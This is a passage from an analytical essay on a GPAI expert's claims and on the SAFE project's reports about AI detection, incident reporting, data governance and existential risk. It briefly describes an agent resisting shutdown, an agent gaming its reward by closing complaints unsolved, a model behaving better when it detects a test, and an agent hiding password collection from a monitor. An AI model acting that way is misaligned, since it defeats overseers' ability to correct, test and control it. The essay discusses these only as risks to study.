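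The provision for a free public detector is in a separate, voluntary code of practice, which independent experts completed in June 2026. Companies that sign it must use at least two layers of marking, typically a watermark plus information stored in the file. They must also give the public free detection tools, though access may be more restricted for watermarks in free-form text. Together, the Act and the code contain most of what Knott and colleagues asked for, but neither requires anyone to demonstrate a reliable detector before releasing a model. Martinez was early and overstated GPAI's part, but she backed an idea that Europe largely adopted.

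Her claim about the United States is weaker. She didn't name an executive order, but she most likely meant the one President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, which told the Commerce Department to identify ways of labelling and detecting AI-generated content. The order did not require a detector as a condition of release, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. No public evidence shows that GPAI's work shaped the order.

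### The Hiroshima reporting framework

One of her agencies, Premium Speakers, goes further and credits her with leading a G7 initiative on the safety of AI systems "that has become the OECD HAIP reporting framework". HAIP stands for Hiroshima AI Process. Under the framework, companies publicly answer questions about how they manage risk. The questions are based on the 11 actions in the G7's voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI.

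The official history is different. According to *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024), published by the British government, a G7 working group under Italy's presidency oversaw the drafting in 2024. The OECD supported it, with advice from experts in business, universities and civil society. Twenty organisations from ten countries tested the draft between July and September. Business at OECD's *Statement on the G7 Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework* (2025) says that leading AI developers informed the OECD's work. Neither account mentions Martinez or GPAI.

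Martinez may have been one of the experts consulted, but that is very different from leading the work. Speakers Associates makes the more believable claim that work she led "fed into" the Hiroshima Process, since the G7 did ask for GPAI's support. The stronger wording may come from confusion over GPAI's merger with the OECD, because the merged partnership now treats the framework as part of its work. At the partnership's 2026 meeting in India, ministers listed wider participation in the framework among their priorities (GPAI, 2026).

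The framework has grown slowly. When it opened in February 2025, thirteen companies, including Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, had pledged to report, according to the OECD's *How the G7's new AI reporting framework could shape the future* (2025). The first round produced 25 reports, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. A simpler version for smaller firms followed in May 2026, when the OECD (2026) counted more than 50 pledges. The reports make companies easier to compare, but companies write their own and participation is voluntary.

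### Who has to answer

Martinez wanted companies to deliver safe AI and governments to act faster, and she thought GPAI could help both. She did not say who could stop a company that refused. GPAI could only advise, so a developer could have ignored its experts without penalty. In her letter she acknowledged that citizens blame governments for reacting late, and she offered GPAI as proof that governments and scientists work for the greater good. She closed the Kyoto session by saying that governments "truly do" care about people. They may, but someone harmed by an AI system needs an authority to complain to, and GPAI was only an advisory body.

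Knott and colleagues were more realistic on this point. They expected some companies to refuse to provide a detector voluntarily, so they wanted national laws. In a later paper, Knott and others from the GPAI project argued that media and search companies should also have a duty to use detectors. A watermark on a fake video doesn't help viewers if the site showing it never checks for it. Friedl makes a related complaint about the EU's approach, which puts the duty to mark content on AI providers, whereas China also puts duties on platforms and users.

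Criticism of GPAI's influence also came from inside. Iida said in Kyoto that Japan had wanted to "improve the weakness of GPAI", meaning its difficulty in getting its message to the rest of the world. Japan's remedies were a ministerial declaration, more than 20 public events around the Tokyo summit and a new support centre in Tokyo. Alan Paic, who ran GPAI's secretariat, was more positive. He said GPAI had achieved "a very significant impact", citing the detection mechanisms that some countries had already put into their laws. Asked about future work, Martinez said that GPAI's experts brought in specialists from wherever people were building AI, and that "there's nothing like it".

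Paic's example was the best available, but the EU's AI Act was still a draft in October 2023. Iida also missed the larger problem, since better publicity would not have given GPAI any power over developers. India, about to take the chair, hoped to make GPAI an independent body with a standing in AI like the World Health Organization's in health. Nine months later, GPAI's members merged it into the OECD's work.

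## The SAFE project, data governance and existential risk

GPAI's Safety and Assurance of Generative AI (SAFE) project grew out of Martinez's 2023 town hall and continued after the merger. GPAI first described SAFE as a standing group of experts who would answer governments' questions about generative AI and cover whatever the four working groups didn't.

By the end of 2023 the plan had become more ambitious. According to GPAI Tokyo Expert Support Center's *SAFE Project*, the experts would map existing work on AI safety, assess how effective and feasible each solution was, and then present the solutions to governments. The merger in July 2024 put SAFE directly under the OECD, with support from the new Tokyo centre. Martinez became co-lead with Cyrus Hodes, another GPAI expert who had argued for the project. They divided it into three tracks. Martinez led the two on large language models,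 which covered technical safety and data governance. Hodes led the third, on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks.

The centre invited about 400 experts and selected 18. GPAI Tokyo Expert Support Center's *Report on the SAFE Project Plenary Meeting* (2024) dates their first meeting to 10 October, and the project finished that December after seven working group meetings. The short schedule probably explains why SAFE produced a lot of mapping and not much assessment.

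Two reports published in September 2025 each open with a notice that GPAI and OECD members did not approve them and that they do not reflect the members' positions. GPAI Tokyo Expert Support Center's *Publication of the SAFE Project Report* (2025) calls SAFE "a direct OECD project", but this describes who ran the project and does not imply that members agreed with it. The OECD's page for the first report, *GPAI SAFE project report* (2025), attributes the opinions solely to the authors.

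Martinez led the report on language models and was one of its six authors. Hodes wrote the AGI report with Vincent Corruble, and its acknowledgements credit Martinez only with helping to steer the project. Neither report establishes what either co-lead personally believes.

### How to check a model

*Technical Trustworthiness and Data Governance Assurance of Models* (Cortés, Yoshinaga and colleagues, 2025) reviews how governments and developers were already checking AI models, without running any tests of its own. It concedes that "safety" seems to have no agreed definition and that its meaning varies between languages. It describes "trustworthiness" more fully, as a combination of fairness, robustness, explainability, transparency, privacy and accountability.

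The report lists five ways to check a model. Researchers can study its internal calculations to find out how it reaches an answer, which is called mechanistic interpretability. They can audit its data and training, measure how accurate and relevant its answers are, or trace bad answers back to their causes. They can also attack it, for example by asking it to play a character who would break the model's rules. For AGI, the report adds "defence in depth", which means using several safeguards, including a kill switch, so that one can catch what another misses.

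The more practical of the eight recommendations are to treat fairness as part of safety, strengthen cooperation between national AI safety institutes, develop industry standards and report AI failures in more detail. Others are much broader, such as protecting human creativity as a human right and having governments police social media more strictly because the platforms have stopped doing so.

The most drastic recommendation concerns agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with some independence. Cortés and colleagues wanted governments to monitor them more closely and "challenge companies to stop their developments". They did not specify what evidence should trigger a stop, or what a government should do if a company refused. Companies kept developing agents, which are now ordinary commercial products.

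Their explanation of the danger is also weak. They argue that AGI copies human intelligence, which is biological and "therefore seeks to exist", so an agent might resist being switched off. But software didn't evolve by competing to survive, so there's no obvious reason for it to inherit that instinct. A better argument is that an agent can't finish its task if someone switches it off, so even a mundane task could give it a reason to avoid shutdown.

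An addendum from September 2025 comes closer to this. It warns that developers find it hard to specify fully what they want to reward, and that an agent may "exploit loopholes" in what they do specify. For instance, a customer service agent rewarded for closing complaints might close them without solving anything. The addendum is less careful with terminology, using "model collapse" for a fault in which one kind of generator keeps producing similar outputs. Researchers call that mode collapse, while model collapse usually means the decline of models trained on other models' output.

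### One failure, from report to repair

The recommendation on reporting failures is the most developed. Existing incident databases mostly record what went wrong in the world. Cortés and colleagues wanted reports detailed enough to show which part of a system failed, as is normal in aerospace and nuclear power. Suppose a hospital uses AI to sort letters from family doctors, and an urgent letter ends up in the routine queue. The check would go roughly like this:

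1. The hospital reports the error, without the patient's name, to a database that other hospitals and developers can search.
2. Investigators decide what kind of failure it was. A clerk may have scanned the wrong page (human), the training data may have had few patients like this one (data), the model may have misread a clear letter (model or code), or a server may have timed out and sent everything to "routine" (computing environment).
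3. The developer counts such failures against running time. Four failures in 10,000 hours give a mean time between failures of 2,500 hours.
4. The developer repairs the faulty part and watches whether the interval gets longer.

The proposal is sensible, mainly because of the second step. Retraining the model wouldn't fix the server, and nobody could tell from a database entry that only read "AI delays cancer referral" whether the model or the server needed fixing.

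The third step is harder to borrow from engineering because a pump does much the same thing every hour, while a language model may get a new kind of request. The developer may also replace the model with a version whose failure rate nobody knows. The count also includes only the failures somebody noticed. A patient whose letter went to the wrong queue may wait longer and never find out why.

Failures that haven't happened yet are harder still. If testers run 3,000 independent trials and see no failures, the true failure rate could be as high as about 1 in 1,000, at 95% confidence. (At that rate, the chance of 3,000 clean trials is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%.) A model used a million times a day could then fail up to about 1,000 times a day. This bound assumes that the trials resemble real use, which they don't if the model can detect a test and behaves better during one.

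Government testers have also run into more mundane limits. The British and American safety institutes tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release, covering biology, hacking, software development and how well its safeguards worked. They called the result a partial assessment, made in limited time. Their joint test of OpenAI's o1 left out the safeguards, and Cortés and colleagues note that the published evaluation doesn't explain why. Both tests depended on the companies' willingness to share their models. Cortés and colleagues praise this voluntary approach as "the most appropriate and rewarding", but they also warn that companies may cooperate only where the law requires it.

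Experts had not settled these problems by 2026. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) separates cases where advanced AI fits badly with established risk management from cases where people agree on good practice but carry it out poorly. The failure count looks like the first kind of problem, and the missing safeguards test may be the second. The paper lists such problems but doesn't propose solutions. For now, a test that finds no failures is decent evidence that a model didn't do a particular thing under particular conditions, but much weaker evidence that it is safe in general.

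### Where training data comes from

Martinez's other track dealt with what goes into a model. Cortés and colleagues use several terms for this without defining them, but their usual meanings are easy to see with an example. Take a holiday photograph that somebody posted online in 2015 and that a developer later put in a training set:

- **Provenance:** Who took it, and where did the developer get it?
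- **Lineage:** What has happened to it since? A data company may have cropped it and had software write a caption.
- **Integrity:** Did anyone corrupt or tamper with the file on the way?
- **Veracity:** Is the caption true?
- **Permitted use:** Did the law, a licence or the people involved allow anyone to train a model on it?

The photograph could pass the first four checks and still fail the last. Cortés and colleagues recognise this problem. They list consent among the difficulties that grow with the volume of data, and note that legal data may still be irresponsible to use. They wanted industry to adopt tools that track where data came from and what happened to it, so auditors could check.

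They are less convincing on privacy law. They blame European and American privacy rules for leaving developers with narrow, outdated data, which they think makes models more likely to make things up. But models also invent quotations from famous novels, which privacy law doesn't keep out of training sets. The report also describes Instagram posts as "indirectly owned by Meta". Platforms usually take a broad licence to use posts, while users keep the copyright. The result may feel the same to someone who objects to AI training, but the remedy is different, because a law could narrow the licence without having to return ownership to users.

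GPAI had already held workshops on standard licences for AI data and models, which Martinez praised in her 2023 letter. The Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition in Munich and Duke University helped organise them. They aimed to develop standard contract terms so that organisations could share data and models responsibly and efficiently. Without such terms, a developer who combines 50 datasets may face 50 different contracts, only some of which allow commercial use. A few standard licences could let the developer quickly see which datasets they may combine. Martinez called the project an example of "real solutions for real problems beyond policy".

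Standard licences mostly help organisations, though. A hospital that licenses its scans to a developer can ban resale and any attempt to identify patients, but the patients aren't parties to the contract. Whether they can refuse, see what the developer holds or get paid depends on the law and on what the hospital promised them. A company can therefore have excellent data governance, with every file traced and licensed, without giving patients any say in how their data is used.

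Martinez does not appear to have stated a personal view on consent, ownership or payment for training data. In a 2023 interview with the trade magazine Travel Weekly, she was asked about the vast amounts of data that language models need, and she ranked energy use as the most concerning issue and data quality second. Asked directly about privacy and security, she talked about models inventing facts, an accuracy problem that would remain even if everyone in the training data had consented. These answers, together with her 2022 advice that banks open their data to more staff, suggest that she thinks about data mainly from the side of the organisation that uses it. She may hold unpublished views on individual rights.

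### What she has said about existential risk

Existential risk from AI is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. Martinez seems to have come closest to the subject under her own name in one sentence of the 2023 letter. She wrote that people blame the AI community for making something that could put the world on "auto-destruction mode", just as citizens blame governments for reacting late.

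In this remark about reputation, Martinez was reporting what people accuse AI scientists of, without endorsing or rejecting the accusation. The harms she herself listed, such as bias and misinformation, were all current, and her 2018 mention of Musk and Hawking was about machines that pass for people.

The *Travel Weekly* interview suggests the same. Asked what concerned her about AI, she described GPAI's work to keep it "safe, lawful and focused on human needs" and did not mention extinction. She also said that language models "do not think outside of language" or their ability to write code and generate images, and that nobody could feed them the data to cover all knowledge. Models have since become far more capable than her description suggests. Someone who held the view she expressed in 2023 would have had little reason to expect AGI from language models soon. However, she was talking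 to travel companies about chatbots and may have answered differently elsewhere.

SAFE is the main evidence to the contrary. At its first meeting, Martinez and Hodes presented all three tracks together and stressed the need to map safety solutions. This shows that she thought AGI belonged in the project, but not how likely she thought a catastrophe was. The report she co-wrote goes further than her interviews. Its unsigned foreword says that "some AI researchers", whom it doesn't name, forecast a "point of no return" around 2027 or 2028 unless developers change how they train models.

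The AGI report is more explicit. Hodes and Corruble (2025), in *Mapping the Global AI Safety Risks and Solutions Landscape*, define existential risk as a threat to human survival or to civilisation's long-term future, and loss of control as people losing the ability to direct AI systems. They begin with a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, which they summarise as a 5% chance of extinction. According to their footnote, almost 58% of respondents gave a 5% chance of extinction or another extremely bad outcome, while between 37.8% and 51.4% gave at least 10%. If these groups were separate, they would add up to as much as 109%, so the first figure must mean "at least 5%".

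They also cite estimates of 20% from Elon Musk and 10–25% from Anthropic's Dario Amodei, though Amodei's covers civilisation-scale catastrophe, not only extinction. Such numbers are informed guesses at best. Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind, who signed a 2023 statement on extinction risk, told Fortune (2026) that the chance is "not zero" and that anything more exact would be guessing. Martinez did not make any of these estimates.

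### GRASP

The AGI track's main product was a database that connects risks to possible solutions. It grew into GRASP (Global Risk and AI Safety Preparedness), a project at the Mohammed Bin Rashid School of Government in Dubai funded by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on large-scale risks from AI. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, supervised the technical work. According to *AI safety solutions mapping*, an article on the OECD's website, GRASP covers eight areas of risk. Two are loss of control and the race to build advanced AI, but the other six, including discrimination, privacy and misinformation, cover harms that already happen.

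The database pairs the risk of loss of control with monitoring and containment. Suppose an agent assigned to tidy a company's files starts collecting passwords. A monitor flags this as unusual, and a second system cuts the agent off from the network. This works only if the monitor recognises the behaviour, the agent hasn't learned to hide it, and the agent can't reach the controls that would isolate it. A policymaker can learn from a database entry that such tools exist, but not whether they would work against a very capable system.

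Hodes and Corruble acknowledge most of this. They write that the database "primarily catalogs available solutions", and they advise users to consult experts before choosing one. They also suggest that risks with few mapped solutions probably deserve more money and attention. That's a reasonable first guess, but the report's version has only about 80 articles, so a gap may mean that nobody had written the article yet. Having many solutions to a problem also doesn't mean that any of them is good. The published report still has a placeholder where the database's web address should be, which raises doubts about the final checks.

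Hodes has been the public voice of GRASP. When GRASP launched, ITEdgeNews quoted him on the need to deal with AI's risks before they "spiral out of control", but that quotation, too, is not evidence of what Martinez thinks.

### Present harms or loss of control

Fundación Bankinter's *What if AI spirals out of control?* presents two researchers' views on AI risk. Iyad Rahwan, who studies AI's effects on politics, economics and trust, does not see a rogue superintelligence as the greatest risk. Shahar Avin, who designs scenarios in which humanity could face extinction, warns that AI might pursue goals that irreversibly clash with ours.

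The best case for putting present harms first is that people can learn from them. If a lender's software treats poor districts unfairly, investigators can find the affected customers, measure the damage and check whether a repair worked. This work also builds regulators and reporting systems that would be useful against more capable AI. People who spend money on preventing an imagined catastrophe get no such feedback, and they may spend it on the wrong problem.

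The best argument for preparing for loss of control is that people can learn from a failure only if they survive it. If they permanently lose control of AI, they can't improve the safeguards and try again. The work also has to begin early because nobody knows how much time there is. Yoshua Bengio made this argument to Canadian parliamentarians, in testimony available on openparliament.ca. He thought machines would almost certainly surpass people in many areas, in a few years or a few decades, and he worried about the immense power of whoever controlled them.

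The harms Martinez names in her statements and her preference for practical tools mostly support the first case. Her work on SAFE supports the second case's claim that governments should know what safeguards exist before they need them. She does not appear to have said publicly whether she thinks AI could cause human extinction.

The two cases also require different powers. In the *Travel Weekly* interview, Martinez said regulation doesn't fix every issue "like a Swiss Army knife" and called shared principles "a more viable way" to get agreement. Shared principles can work for harms that companies can correct after a complaint, but they are poorly suited to preventing an irreversible harm, which a single company could cause by ignoring them. The SAFE recommendation that governments challenge companies to stop developing agents goes well beyond anything she has said on her own.
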